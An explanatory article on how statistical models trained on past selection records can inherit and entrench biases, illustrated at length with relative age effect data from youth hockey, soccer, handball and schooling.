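# How learned objectives inherit and entrench the distortions of past selection

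## Selection decisions, training targets and the relative age effect

The relative age effect is the over-representation of people born soon after the cut-off date for their age group or school year among those selected for a team, a school programme or some other scarce place. The oldest children in a group can be almost a year older than the youngest, and selectors tend to mistake their extra growth and practice for talent. The effect matters outside sport and schools because many statistical models learn from records of past selections. If the selectors favoured an irrelevant trait, a model can learn to favour it too, and the decisions people make with that model supply the data for the next one.

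### Two boys and a database

In an ice hockey league that groups players by calendar year, a boy born on 4 January and another born on 4 December of the same year might both come to a trial in the autumn of the year they turn ten. The January boy is eleven months older, which is about a tenth of either boy's life so far. He is taller, skates faster and has probably had more practice. A coach with one academy place left gives it to him, which is sensible if the aim is to win this season.

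The academy then gives him more ice time, better coaching and more games. The December boy plays in a recreational league and quits at twelve. Barnsley (2025) tells much the same story in *40-years of relative age effects*, using two invented players, Sam (born 9 February) and Mike (born 15 November). As an adult, Mike plays in a Sunday morning scrimmage and wonders how things would have gone if he had been born two months later.

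Some years on, the academy wants a model to help it screen nine-year-olds, and an analyst opens the archive. With made-up values, the two rows might look like this:

| | Relative age (A) | Features from the trial (X) | Selected (D) | Adult ability (Y) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January boy | 11 | 141 cm, 5.1 s sprint, coach's mark 8 | 1 | 7 out of 10 |
| December boy | 0 | 134 cm, 5.6 s sprint, coach's mark 6 | 0 | (blank) |

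A counts the full months from a child's birth to the end of the selection year, so a higher number means an older child. X stands for the features, meaning whatever the model gets to see about a case. The analyst may leave A out of X, but that doesn't hide it, since height and sprint time carry part of the same information. D is the selection decision, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Y is the outcome of interest, the thing the selector wanted to predict all along. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, use X, D and Y in the same way, and observe that the typical data behind a risk model consist of X and Y alone, as if nobody had decided anything. (Notation varies. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write Y* for the outcome of interest and keep Y for the recorded stand-in.)

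The analyst now has to choose a *training target*, the recorded quantity that the model will learn to predict. Adult ability would be the natural choice, but half of that column is empty. The columns for the decision and the coach's marks are both full, and the analyst could use the marks as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome of interest. Choices like this are common and not especially careless. Institutions collect most of their data for administrative purposes, as Liu and colleagues point out, and modellers use what is available. Hospitals keep billing records, for example, so widely used tools predict a patient's future cost instead of the patient's need. White patients on average spend more than equally sick Black patients, and *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) cites this difference to show how accurate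 predictions of cost can still misjudge need.

A model's target gives it a *learned objective*, the standard of a good case that it then applies or optimises. If the target is D, the learned objective is roughly "resembles the boys our coaches took", whereas the academy wanted "will be good at twenty-five". Grondin (2024), in *To be or not to be born at the right time*, expresses this gap as a question for the coach: will the younger player be as good in a year as the older one is today? A coach who wants to win can ignore the question, but finding talent, whether by a coach or a model, requires answering it.

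A *selection artifact* is a pattern in the data that comes from how people selected the cases, not from the outcome of interest. One example is a surplus of January birthdays in an academy's archive. An artifact can also be a missing pattern. Grondin reports that ice hockey players born in different parts of the year hardly differ in body measurements. This is probably because small December boys rarely reach the teams that researchers measure, so the finding doesn't show that relative age is unrelated to size.

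### Three faults in the record

The academy's archive can have three kinds of problem. They are easy to confuse because all three can occur in the same table, but they need different fixes.

When the training target is D, the coaches' selection decision, the model learns to predict what the coaches would have done. A model that did this perfectly would fully reproduce their preference for older boys. Isley and colleagues study this problem in hiring and university admissions, where past evaluations often serve as labels because nothing better is available. They prove that when past evaluations gave one group an unearned bonus, a model trained on them inherits that bonus to the extent that its inputs reveal group membership. In the hockey archive, height and sprint time partly reveal which boys are older.

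A biased model does not prove that the decisions it learned from were biased, though. Amazon built a hiring algorithm that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and most commentators blamed biased hiring in the past. Isley and colleagues suggest instead that the model may have lacked a job-relevant feature correlated with gender and used gendered words as a proxy for it. They found a case of this when they trained a model on a master's programme's actual admissions scores, before adding any artificial bias. The model scored the male-presenting version of an application 0.67 points lower on average than the female-presenting version. The gap almost vanished when they used a broader set of features, which suggests that the admissions officers had not been biased.

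**The missing outcome.** Suppose the analyst insists on Y and trains only on rows where it exists. Those rows belong to boys whom the academy took. Data of this kind have *selective labels*: the outcome is on record only for cases that a past decision-maker selected. The damage can go well beyond a smaller sample. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to read electrocardiograms, using patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test. Among tested patients the models ranked risk fairly well, scoring 0.74 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among untested patients they scored 0.38 to 0.48, worse than a coin toss. (Nobody had the test result for the untested, so the researchers had to judge those predictions by serious cardiac events over the next 30 days, which is an imperfect substitute.)

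Their explanation is that when doctors test a patient whose electrocardiogram looks normal, they are usually worried by something else, such as the symptoms or a blood result, that isn't in the model's data. Facts that influence a decision but are missing from the data are called *unrecorded information*. Because of them, a normal-looking electrocardiogram can be associated with disease among tested patients. Similarly, the December boys who get into an academy may have been chosen for something that the trial sheet doesn't show.

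Sport occasionally provides data on people whom selectors passed over. Grondin describes a study of 15- and 16-year-old hockey players whom teams had not taken in the first two rounds of a draft. Three years later, scouts named the ones they now wished they had picked early: 7 of the 44 born from January to June and 8 of the 26 born from July to December. Fifteen players are too few to settle anything, but most archives contain even less information about the people passed over.

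The academy coached the January boy for years, so his 7 out of 10 is partly its own work. Let Y(1) be the ability a boy would reach with an academy place and Y(0) the ability he would reach without one. Each boy either gets a place or doesn't, so no archive holds both numbers. Liu and colleagues use two examples to explain when this matters. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because umbrellas don't affect the rain, but a physician deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know what the drug does. An academy place is more like the drug. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a worse form of the same problem in lending. A lender charges a risky-looking applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, and the default then seems to confirm that the applicant was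 risky.

An analyst can avoid copying past decisions by choosing another target, and researchers can fill in missing outcomes by tracing the rejected boys and measuring them as adults. But tracing them does not undo the effect of selection on the outcome itself. The December boy can be measured at twenty-five, but the researcher will observe Y(0), his outcome without the academy's coaching, while the academy wanted to know Y(1), his outcome with it. A study that followed every child and simply compared those born in January with those born in December would attribute the effect of coaching to birth date.

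Guerdan and colleagues put all of this into a single causal diagram, which is the closest published basis for the division. They call a target's misrepresentation of the outcome of interest measurement error, and a copied decision is an extreme case of it. They treat selective labels and the effects of interventions separately, and add two complications. Past decisions depended on people's characteristics, and unrecorded information may have influenced both the decision and the outcome. The second complication, confounding, is more troublesome because it can invalidate the standard statistical corrections for the other faults.

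### From one decision to the next

The faults describe a table at one moment. The process that produces the table and then extends it has four steps:

1. A selector makes a distorted decision, such as preferring older children for their size.
2. Someone records the decision, and perhaps an outcome for those selected.
3. An analyst fits a model to the record, and the model's learned objective absorbs the distortion.
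4. People use the model to make new decisions, and these produce new records.

Step 4 leads back to step 3 whenever someone retrains the model on the new records. Pagan and colleagues count this as a loop when the decision determines which cases enter the training data. A hiring model, for example, learns about the skills only of the people the company hired. If new cases enter the data whatever the decision was, the decision does not affect the data through that route. Theorists use the term *performative prediction* for the general situation in which deploying a model changes the distribution of the data it predicts.

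Decisions can also change who appears in the data. Speech recognition products work less well for non-native speakers, so some stop using them, and the next version is trained on even fewer such voices. The December-born boy who quits at twelve is similarly missing from the next trial's data. But Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce biases, depending on which part of the process the decision feeds into. The outcome to watch for is *entrenchment*, in which a selection artifact persists after its original cause has gone.

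### Why birth dates make a good test

Researchers had documented the influence of birth dates in schools since the 1960s, and they discovered it twice in sport. Simon Grondin, who was born in November, played hockey under a 1 January cut-off and baseball under a 1 August cut-off, and noticed that the baseball cut-off suited him better. He studied the effect in a master's thesis at the Université de Sherbrooke in 1982 and, with Deshaies and Nault, in an article in 1984. They found a strong effect in competitive hockey in Québec and generally none in volleyball, except in regional elite teams of 14- and 15-year-old boys. Grondin takes this to mean that competition for places drives the effect and that physical contact isn't necessary.

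Also in 1984, and unaware of this work, Paula Barnsley noticed an odd pattern in the birth dates on Canadian junior hockey rosters. The following year she, Roger Barnsley and A. H. Thompson published *Hockey Success and Birthdate*, which reported that players born in the first three months of the year outnumbered those born in the last three by more than four to one in two leading junior leagues. *40 years of relative age effects in sport* (Kelly, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) credits the 1985 article with coining the term "relative age effect". The 1985 abstract presents the results as "another example" of that effect, so the phrase may be a little older.

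Researchers who study biased selection need to know what unbiased selection would have looked like, and they usually don't. This is why Isley and colleagues had to treat the admissions scores as if they were the truth and then inject a bias of known size. Relative age comes much closer to providing the missing benchmark. The cut-off date is an administrative choice that could as easily have been in another month, sports bodies routinely record birth dates, and there is little reason to expect long-run talent to depend on birth month, at least before selection and coaching affect it. Researchers therefore divide the selection year into birth quarters, Q1 to Q4 counted from the cut-off date, and compare each quarter's share of the selected players with its share of births, which is close to 25%.

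Québec moved its hockey cut-off date to 1 October for six seasons and then moved it back, which allowed a direct test of the rival idea that winter babies are simply better at hockey. *Temporal plasticity of the relative age effect in ice hockey*, a 2015 study by Lavoie, Laurencelle, Grondin and Trudeau, found that the advantage moved with the cut-off within a couple of seasons. This settles the role of the date but leaves open how much of the effect comes from body size and how much from experience or coaches' expectations. Kelly and colleagues still find too few studies that identify the underlying causes.

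The comparison with learned models is limited because the selectors in this literature are mostly people. The evidence therefore bears most directly on steps 1 and 2, and on what happens when human selectors repeat them year after year. Steps 3 and 4, which involve a learned model, need separate evidence. Relative age is also only a rough guide to how physically mature a particular child is. Grondin cites an old study of 11- and 12-year-olds at a Québec tournament whose skeletal ages ranged from 7 to 14, and Kelly and colleagues insist that relative age and biological maturity are separate. Correcting for birth date therefore does not help a child who was born in January but matures late.

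The largest difference is that the effect of relative age fades as children grow up. The British Psychological Society's *Happy birthday?* summarises international school tests across 19 OECD countries, in which the youngest pupils in a year scored 4 to 12 percentiles lower at about age nine and 2 to 9 percentiles lower at about thirteen. A selector who misjudges people by sex, ethnic group or family background can go on doing so for their whole careers, so hockey may understate how long a distortion lasts elsewhere. The fading is useful because it removes the original cause. An age gap of eleven months can explain why one ten-year-old outskates another, but it explains very little about the difference between two men of twenty-five, so a surplus of Q1 players among adults is mostly left over from earlier selection.

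## How a cut-off date changes who is selected

The four-to-one ratio in Canadian junior hockey comes from the birth dates of 1,048 players on 1983 rosters. Barnsley and A. H. Thompson found 435 from Q1, 315 from Q2, 196 from Q3 and 102 from Q4. Barnsley later looked at the junior leagues' 2023 rosters and found almost the same distribution, with about 40% of players born in the first quarter and about 10% in the last. (Kelly and colleagues, summarising his comparison, put the last quarter nearer 12.5%.) He found a similar pattern in the under-17 and under-20 soccer World Cups of 1989 and 2023. Barnsley calls the 2023 analysis informal, and it consists of comparing charts by eye, but that is probably good enough for gaps this wide.

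### Counting birthdays

Researchers usually express the effect as an odds ratio, which divides the odds of selection for a child born in Q1 by the odds for a child born in Q4. A value of 1 means that birth quarter makes no difference. For an example, take the boys whom German regional coaches sent to the national handball federation's selection camps between 2010 and 2020. Thieschäfer, Schorer and colleagues (2025), in *Selection biases in elite youth handball*, counted 2,340 of them, 888 born in Q1 and 326 in Q4. Let N1 and N4 be the numbers of German boys born in those two quarters. The odds for a Q1 boy are 888 / (N1 − 888), but so few boys ever reach the camp that the subtraction hardly matters. So, to a close approximation:

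odds ratio = (888 / N1) ÷ (326 / N4) = (888 / 326) × (N4 / N1)

If the two quarters have equal numbers of births, the last term is 1 and the odds ratio is 2.72.

Thieschäfer and colleagues themselves report 3.78 for the same boys because they calculate different odds. They divide the number of Q1 players by the number of all other players at the camp (888 / 1,452 = 0.61), do the same for Q4 (326 / 2,014 = 0.16), and take the ratio of the two. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is always further from 1 than the usual figure, so anyone who compares it with odds ratios from other papers will think selection in German handball is more skewed than it is.

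The figure of 2.72 is for players near the top of a system, and the figures for ordinary players are much lower. *Origins of Relative Age Effects in Youth Football* (Romann, Rüeger and colleagues, 2020) analysed the 101,991 children and adolescents whom Swiss soccer clubs had licensed and assigned to a team in 2019. The odds ratio across the whole registry was 1.06, which is almost no effect. It was 1.44 in the under-8s, 1.24 in the under-10s and 1.13 in the under-12s, and it stayed close to 1 from the under-14s upwards.

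The effect also varied with the level of the team. Many Swiss clubs sort the children of one age category into stronger and weaker teams. Q1 children were overrepresented in the first teams (odds ratio 1.29) and slightly underrepresented in the last teams (0.85). Teams that clubs formed without selection showed no obvious effect.

Averages over many samples hide this spread. Romann and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, the first of which, by Cobley and colleagues (2009), covered 14 sports and found the largest effects in basketball and soccer. The second, a 2018 review of girls' and women's sport by Smith, Weir and colleagues, found a pooled odds ratio of 1.25 (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.30). That figure combines village clubs with national squads, so it is a poor estimate of the effect in either.

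Girls generally show a weaker effect than boys. Andrew, Barraclough and colleagues (2025) studied the national teams of North America, Central America and the Caribbean in *Relative age effect at Concacaf championships*. Among the under-17 boys, 174 came from Q1 and 52 from Q4. Among the under-17 girls, the counts were 113 and 100, and the female players as a whole showed no effect. Some of the boys' Q1 surplus can last into adult careers. *Relative age selection bias does not translate into a playing-time advantage* reports that 36.0% of 789 players in Serie A, Italy's top men's league, came from Q1 and 18.6% from Q4.

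| Players | Share from Q1 | Share from Q4 | Q1 players per Q4 player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canadian junior hockey, 1983 (Barnsley) | 41.5% | 9.7% | 4.3 |
| Concacaf under-17 boys (Andrew and colleagues) | 43.4% | 13.0% | 3.3 |
| German handball camps, boys (Thieschäfer and colleagues) | 37.9% | 13.9% | 2.7 |
| German handball camps, girls (Thieschäfer and colleagues) | 34.7% | 16.3% | 2.1 |
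| Serie A, men (*Relative age selection bias does not translate into a playing-time advantage*) | 36.0% | 18.6% | 1.9 |
| Concacaf under-17 girls (Andrew and colleagues) | 29.8% | 26.4% | 1.1 |

### Children who never register

All of these ratios use births as the baseline, which assumes that children born in different months take up the sport equally often. Suppose 100 children from Q1 join a club for every 80 from Q4, and a fair recruiter takes one in ten of each. The recruiter ends up with ten Q1 players for every eight from Q4, and a researcher who compares them with national births will wrongly report a bias in recruitment.

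Delorme, Boiché and Raspaud (2010), in *Relative Age Effect in Elite Sports*, knew of no study in any sport that had checked the assumption. They checked it using the birth dates of all 1,831,524 French men and boys licensed by their national soccer federation in 2006–07. It was false in every age category. Among the under-18s, for example, 37,430 players were born in Q4, compared with the 41,379 expected from national births. Late-born boys were underrepresented even among the under-7s.

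They then looked at the 351 French players in the country's top division, of whom 108 came from Q1. This differed statistically significantly from the 85 expected from national births, but not from the 92 expected from the birth dates of licensed players. Delorme and colleagues concluded that much of the earlier evidence for discrimination at the elite level was in doubt, but added that they had not shown that there was no effect.

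They are right about the method, but their own correction removes only a modest part of the effect. The surplus of Q1 professionals falls from 23 to 16, and the odds ratio from about 1.5 to about 1.3. A test on 351 players can easily miss an effect of that size. The shortage of late-born players among licence holders is also modest. In the French counts, the odds ratio for holding a licence is never much above 1.2. A gap of that size could account for most of a small effect, such as the pooled 1.25 for female athletes, but it couldn't produce a ratio of 4.3 unless late-born Canadian boys avoid hockey far more than late-born French boys avoid soccer.

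Studies with a stricter baseline still find a bias. Thieschäfer and colleagues cite evidence that German handball clubs have no practically significant imbalance in the same age groups, so registration can't explain the surplus at the selection camps. *From entry to elite*, a study of Australian rules football, compares each stage of the talent pathway with the birth distribution known from other stages. The bias appears between ages 10 and 12 and grows where competition for places increases. The Swiss first and last teams are a smaller example, since both draw on children who have already joined.

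Using licensed players as the baseline also has a problem, because it leaves out late-born boys who quit after coaches kept putting them in the weakest team, as if they had never cared for the sport. Barnsley and Thompson had all 7,313 registrations from Edmonton's minor hockey association for 1983–84. In the youngest divisions, up to the age of ten, they found no relative age effect, probably because nearly every boy wanted to play. From eleven onwards, fewer of the late-born boys were still registered, and Barnsley presumes that they had left for lack of success and enjoyment. National births are therefore the right baseline for measuring how the whole system affects late-born children, while licensed players are the right one for judging the recruiters at the end of it.

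Not all of the gap comes from coaches, though. Some Swiss clubs have more applicants than places and keep waiting lists. If the clubs had been turning younger children away, those lists should have filled up with late birthdays, and Romann and colleagues expected to find just that. In the under-8 category they found the opposite, a surplus of Q1 children with an odds ratio of 1.48, and in the older categories they found no clear effect. It seems that at six or seven the older children are simply keener to join, or their parents are. (Only 54 of the 1,128 clubs supplied a list.)

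### Moving the date

Belgian soccer closely parallels Québec hockey, where the advantage followed the cut-off date to October and back. Belgium used to start its selection year on 1 August. Helsen, Starkes and Van Winckel (1998) found that players born from August to October were more likely than others to be considered talented, from the 6-to-8 age group onwards, and eventually more likely to play for top clubs and national teams. In 1997 the Belgian federation moved the date to 1 January. *Effect of a change in selection year on success in male soccer players* (Helsen, Starkes and Van Winckel, 2000) compared national youth league players aged 10 to 18 in the last season under the old date and the first season under the new one. The advantage had passed to players born from January to March, and coaches now judged significantly fewer of those born from August to October to be talented.

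As in Québec, the season of birth can't explain the change, because a boy born in September went from being among the oldest in his group in the spring of 1997 to being among the youngest that autumn.

Australian soccer changed its cut-off date in 1989, and the peak in its professionals' birth dates shifted with it. The cut-off for the youth World Cups that Barnsley compared also changed, from 1 August in 1989 to 1 January by 2023. Players born in the first three months after the cut-off made up about 40% of the total both times, even though those months had moved from August to October to January to March.

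American soccer has now changed its cut-off date twice in a decade. In 2015 U.S. Soccer, the national federation, announced that youth age groups would follow the calendar year instead of running from August to July, and it made the rule binding from August 2017. The main purpose was to match the rest of the world. But U.S. Soccer's *Five Things to Know About Birth Year Registration* also presents the change as a way to reduce the relative age effect, which it defines as a bias towards players born earlier in the calendar year. This definition is wrong, because the bias favours players born early in the selection year. The old rule should therefore have favoured August birthdays, and the new one January birthdays.

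Smith, Scarfone and colleagues (2021), in *Confusion Reigns*, collected 262 online posts about the change in American soccer, 14 of which pointed out that the bias would persist and fall on someone else. One person wrote, "They just shifted who is disadvantaged." *The Royal Netherlands Football Association (KNVB) relative age solutions project* states as a fact that this happened. It probably did, given what happened in Belgium, but Smith and colleagues studied opinions and did not compare players' birth dates before and after the change.

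U.S. Soccer dropped the requirement in late 2024. In June 2025 the three largest youth organisations, US Youth Soccer, AYSO and US Club Soccer, announced that they would return to August-to-July groups from the 2026–27 season, having settled on September three months earlier. US Youth Soccer's *Updated Decision on Age Group Formation* (2025) and AYSO's *Age Group Cut-Off Revision for 2026-27* (2025) both explain the change as a way to let children play with others in their school year, and neither mentions relative age. US Club Soccer said in a statement in SoccerWire's *Why youth soccer's governing bodies are adjusting age group cycle* (2025) that it believed no cut-off date reduces the relative age effect or changes the number of players affected. The youth soccer league ECNL took a similar position in August 2026, when it announced a study by Matthew Andrew and Drew Watson. ECNL's *Center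 for Athlete Health and Performance Examines Relative Age Effect* (2026) says the effect is prevalent in American youth soccer and a new date will "simply shift the benefit". The announcement contains no birth-quarter counts, so it is more a well-informed opinion than new data.

US Club Soccer's claim may be a little too strong, because children are grouped by more than one cut-off date. According to the Dutch project, the same children are youngest in both school and sport when the two share a date, whereas different dates spread the disadvantage across more children. An older comparison, *Season-of-birth bias in association football* (2001), fits this idea. It found that the youngest children in groups with a January start, born from September to December, were selected significantly more often than the youngest in groups with a September start, born from May to August. Where the school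 year begins in September, the children born from September to December would have been the oldest in their classes, which may have helped them.

If this is right, the American return to an August cut-off could concentrate the disadvantage on children who are already the youngest at school. U.S. Soccer also says scouts will still have to assess players by birth year, whatever groups the clubs choose, so a girl born in September will be one of the oldest in her club's age group but one of the youngest among the players a national scout compares her with.

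### Size, practice and the coach

Changing the cut-off date can't separate the effects of body size, extra practice and coaches' judgement, but athletics results help to exclude coaches' judgement. Jakobsson, Julin and colleagues (2021), in *Darwinian Selection Discriminates Young Athletes*, compared 244,560 Swedish competitors with the country's births, dividing the year into thirds. About 35% of Swedes are born in the first third and 30% in the last. Among men and boys in the annual lists of best 100-metre times, the shares were 46.1% and 21.0%. Athletes get onto these lists by their times, not a coach's opinion, so the older boys must have been running faster.

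In sports where body size hardly matters, the effect nearly vanishes. Of the male Swedish chess players, 36.1% were born in the first third of the year. Jakobsson and colleagues count chess among the sports with a skewed distribution, but the skew is tiny, even if statistically detectable. Male esports players leaned very slightly the other way. *No relative age effect in professional esports* found no effect in an international sample. For 10,547 of the players, the researchers recalculated birth quarters from the school or sport cut-off date in the player's own country. These results suggest that body size matters a great deal. They don't prove it, because most professional gamers also haven't come up through annual age groups, and without age groups there is no reason to expect an effect.

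Puberty can't be the whole explanation, since the effect already appears in small children. In the Swedish data, 40.7% of competitors aged six or under were born in the first third of the year. Romann and colleagues argue that playing experience and motor, social and cognitive development follow age more closely than they follow physical maturation, and are therefore the likelier causes before puberty. The age gap is also a larger share of a child's life at that stage, up to 12.5% in the under-8s compared with about 6% in the under-16s. *Season-of-birth bias in association football* found that selectors still favoured older players after the researchers had reduced the influence of body mass. But weight is only part of being physically advanced, and birth dates alone can't separate the effects of body size and practice because an older child has more of both.

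In the Swiss clubs, the imbalance was larger where coaches had sorted children into first and last teams, and Romann and colleagues think most of the effect begins with a coach's first selection. They note that coaches of young children often choose the team that can win matches now, as the coach does in the hockey academy example.

### An early birthday is not an early growth spurt

The German handball data show how far relative age and biological maturity can diverge. Thieschäfer and colleagues estimated the age at which each player had grown fastest, using a formula based on height, sitting height, weight and age at the camp.

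The boys at the selection camps had reached their growth spurt at 13.16 years on average, against 14.07 for German boys in general, so the coaches had picked boys who matured almost a year early. The girls had reached theirs at 12.07 years, almost the same as the national average of 12.00. Yet the girls' camps had 783 players from Q1 and only 369 from Q4, so selection can evidently favour the relatively old without favouring early maturers. Thieschäfer and colleagues suggest that most of the girls, at nearly fifteen, were so far past their growth spurt that the late maturers had caught up. If so, size at the time of the camp doesn't explain the surplus of early birthdays, but extra experience or selections made years before might.

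The late-born players at the camps matured a little earlier than the others. Boys born in Q4 reached their growth spurt at 13.03 years and boys born in Q1 at 13.24. For girls, the ages were 11.91 and 12.17. The earlier maturation offset roughly a third of the age gap between the two quarters. It is probably a selection artifact like the one in hockey players' body measurements, since being born in November does not, as far as anyone knows, bring puberty forward. Boys who are both young for their group and slow to mature hardly ever get to the camp.

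The handball finding is less secure than its sample size suggests, for two reasons. The formula tends to estimate a later growth spurt for players who are older when measured, and the Q1 players were older, so some of the difference may come from the formula. Also, *Unveiling pathways*, a study of 80 boys in a Spanish professional soccer academy, found the opposite pattern, with more late maturers among the late-born players. But only about 18 of those boys were born in the second half of the year, so the handball result deserves more weight.

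Germany's national coaches chose 489 boys from the regional teams at the camps for the next stage, 214 from Q1 and 62 from Q4, which raised the ratio of Q1 to Q4 players from 2.7 to 3.5. Although the national coaches, unlike the regional coaches, had estimates of each player's maturity, the boys they picked had matured slightly earlier than the rest. Most of the imbalance existed before the national coaches saw the players. Thieschäfer and colleagues place its origin somewhere between the first selections at county or district level and the choice of the regional teams, at a stage that nobody has yet studied closely.

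## How early selection shapes later ability

A preference for older children can outlast the age gap that caused it, possibly because a place on a good team makes a child better at the sport.

By fourteen, the January boy in the hockey academy may be a better player than he would have been without its ice time and coaching. The coach of the next team up then sees a difference between him and the December boy that no longer depends on their birthdays. Choosing the January boy is now a sound decision on merit, and it gives him more ice time and coaching. *Relative age effects in German youth A and B men's soccer teams* (Heilmann, Kuhlig and Stoll, 2024) calls this the Matthew effect, the tendency of people who are already successful to gain more success.

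If this account is right, a model trained to predict adult ability will favour boys born in January, and its predictions will be accurate even though the academy produced part of the difference in ability.

### Opportunity, expectation and improvement

Of the links in this chain, extra opportunity is the best documented. Lemoyne, Trudeau and Grondin (2023), in *The Relative Age Effect in Ice Hockey*, analysed 7,399 players in 15 junior and minor professional leagues during the 2021–22 season. At the 75th percentile of games played, players born in the first quarter of the year (Q1) had 55 games and those born in the last quarter (Q4) had 52. At the 90th percentile, Q1 players had 63 and Q4 players had 61. The Q1 players did not score significantly more points. These differences of two or three games are small, but all these players already had a place in a league, and the gap between them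 and the boys without one must be far larger.

Teams in the National Hockey League (NHL), the top professional league in North America, take turns claiming young players in an annual draft, so a player's draft slot shows how highly the teams rated him at about eighteen. *Born at the Wrong Time* (Deaner, Lowen and Cobley, 2013) compared players who scored at the same rate once they reached the league, and found that those drafted earlier played more games. Each slot further down the draft meant about 0.7 fewer games over a player's career, and the figure stayed the same after adjusting for position, height, and goals scored and conceded while he was on the ice. Some of this may be good judgement, since teams know things about a player that aren't reflected in his points. The rest is loyalty to an earlier decision, so a model trained to predict career games will partly learn the scouts' first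 opinions.

Coaches may also expect more of older children. High expectations can improve a person's performance, which psychologists call the Pygmalion effect, and Heilmann and colleagues suggest that this happens to early-born players whom academies select. *Relative Age-Related Biases in Objective and Subjective Assessments of Performance* (Leyhr, Bergmann and colleagues, 2021) summarises several small studies of such expectations. Spanish coaches expected early-born players to be fitter and better at soccer, although these players were no taller, heavier or fitter than the others. Portuguese coaches gave lower ratings for potential with each later birth quarter, although the boys did not differ in maturity, fitness or skill. But at English academies, coaches' ratings of match performance had no significant relation to relative age. Leyhr and colleagues analysed 1,300 German coaches' ratings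 of 16,138 boys in the national federation's talent programme, and found only a slight tendency to rate early-born boys higher for current and future level.

So the expectations exist, at least in some places, but they are often weak. These studies did not test whether a coach's higher expectation later made a boy better. *Relative age effect, morphological status and physical performance* describes a model by Hancock and colleagues in which parents, coaches and players reinforce one another's beliefs. The theory is reasonable, but its self-fulfilling part is still mostly inference for birth dates.

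A place in an academy probably makes a boy better than he would have been without it, since it would be strange if years of extra training had no effect. To estimate the size of the effect, researchers would need to follow boys who only just got in and boys who only just missed out. Comparing early-born and late-born players inside an academy doesn't help, because both groups have had the coaching.

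A German study by Votteler and Höner, which Heilmann and colleagues describe, provides some indirect evidence. It followed players through successive age groups and found a stronger relative age effect among those newly selected for a higher level, but no change among those who stayed at the same level. Each new round of selection therefore seems to add to the imbalance. This could be because early-born boys have become better by then or, more simply, because each new selector repeats the old mistake.

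By sixteen, early-born players can be the stronger choice for winning matches. Morganti, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Relative age effects in European soccer*, sorted the 80 teams at five under-17 European Championships by the strength of their relative age effect. Of the 19 teams with the weakest effect, 10 finished in the bottom four of their tournament. However, countries with lower world-ranking points also tended to have weaker effects, so some of those teams probably lost for other reasons.

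### How much of the imbalance reaches adulthood

Heilmann and colleagues compared birth quarters in Germany's top under-17 and under-19 leagues with those in the men's professional third division in the 2022–23 season. (Their abstract gives 3,174 players, but the groups in their tables add up to 3,092.) The surplus of players born in the first quarter (Q1) shrank from one level to the next. Morganti and colleagues found the same decline between the under-17 championships and the senior European Championship of 2024. In *He's Just a Wee Laddie*, Dugdale, McRobert and Unnithan (2021) also found it between Scotland's leading youth academies and 261 Scottish professionals.

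| Players | Share from Q1 | Share from Q4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German under-17 league (Heilmann and colleagues) | 44.0% | 9.4% |
| German under-19 league (Heilmann and colleagues) | 40.6% | 12.8% |
| German third division, born after 1998 (Heilmann and colleagues) | 32.6% | 13.4% |
| German third division, born before 1998 (Heilmann and colleagues) | 29.6% | 20.5% |
| European under-17 championships (Morganti and colleagues) | 44.7% | 10.2% |
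| Senior European Championship (Morganti and colleagues) | 31.7% | 20.0% |
| Scottish leading academies (Dugdale and colleagues) | 40.5% | 11.2% |
| Scottish professionals (Dugdale and colleagues) | 29.1% | 24.5% |

Among the older German professionals, the difference from national births was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.116). That group had only 264 players, though, with 78 born in Q1 and 54 in Q4, so the effect had weakened but may well have persisted. All these comparisons also involve different people at each level. The thirty-year-olds of 2023 went through youth soccer more than ten years before the under-17 players in the same table, when selectors may have behaved differently.

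The imbalance doesn't seem to be fading from one generation to the next. Craig, Enright and colleagues (2025), in *The absence of changes in the relative age effect*, cite an analysis of ten leading European leagues in which the Q1 share rose from 29.3% in 2000 to 31.9% in 2010 and the Q4 share fell from 19.8% to 18.4%.

The shares change between the ages of seventeen and thirty because early selection settles soccer careers less firmly than the Matthew effect suggests. In *Career trajectories, transition rates, and birthdate distributions*, Brustio, McAuley and colleagues (2024) found that fewer than 15% of under-17 internationals in England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain went on to the senior national team. Morganti and colleagues cite a finding that nearly half of the European players at the 2022 men's World Cup had entered a professional academy only after the age of twelve, so a boy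 whom the academies pass over at nine can still get in later.

Schools may offer fewer second chances. The youngest pupils in the OECD tests were still behind at thirteen, and school systems that sort children before that age do so when the gap is larger. In Germany, teachers recommend pupils for an academic or a more basic secondary school at about age ten. Deaner and colleagues cite research finding that these recommendations are substantially biased against the youngest children in the year and have lifelong effects.

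When a teacher recommends the older of two ten-year-olds for an academic school, the teacher may be right that this child would cope better there the following September. The two children then follow different curricula, and by sixteen the one at the academic school knows more. In a model trained on exam results at sixteen, that gap would count as a difference between the pupils, although part of it comes from the schools they attended.

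### Late-born players who get in

Among players who reach a high level, the advantage often shifts to the relatively younger ones. The most informative evidence comes from the NHL draft study, in which Deaner and colleagues followed the careers of all 2,736 Canadian-born players, other than goalkeepers, drafted from 1980 to 2006. They tracked these careers until 2012, using draft slot to measure perceived talent and career games to measure realised talent. If scouts judged everyone equally well, players drafted in the same slot should have equally productive careers on average, whatever their birthdays.

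| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Players drafted | 985 | 820 | 535 | 396 |
| Played at least one NHL game | 48% | 53% | 55% | 65% |
| Played at least 400 games | 13% | 18% | 21% | 25% |
| Estimated extra games at the same draft slot, compared with Q1 | – | 71 | 160 | 162 |

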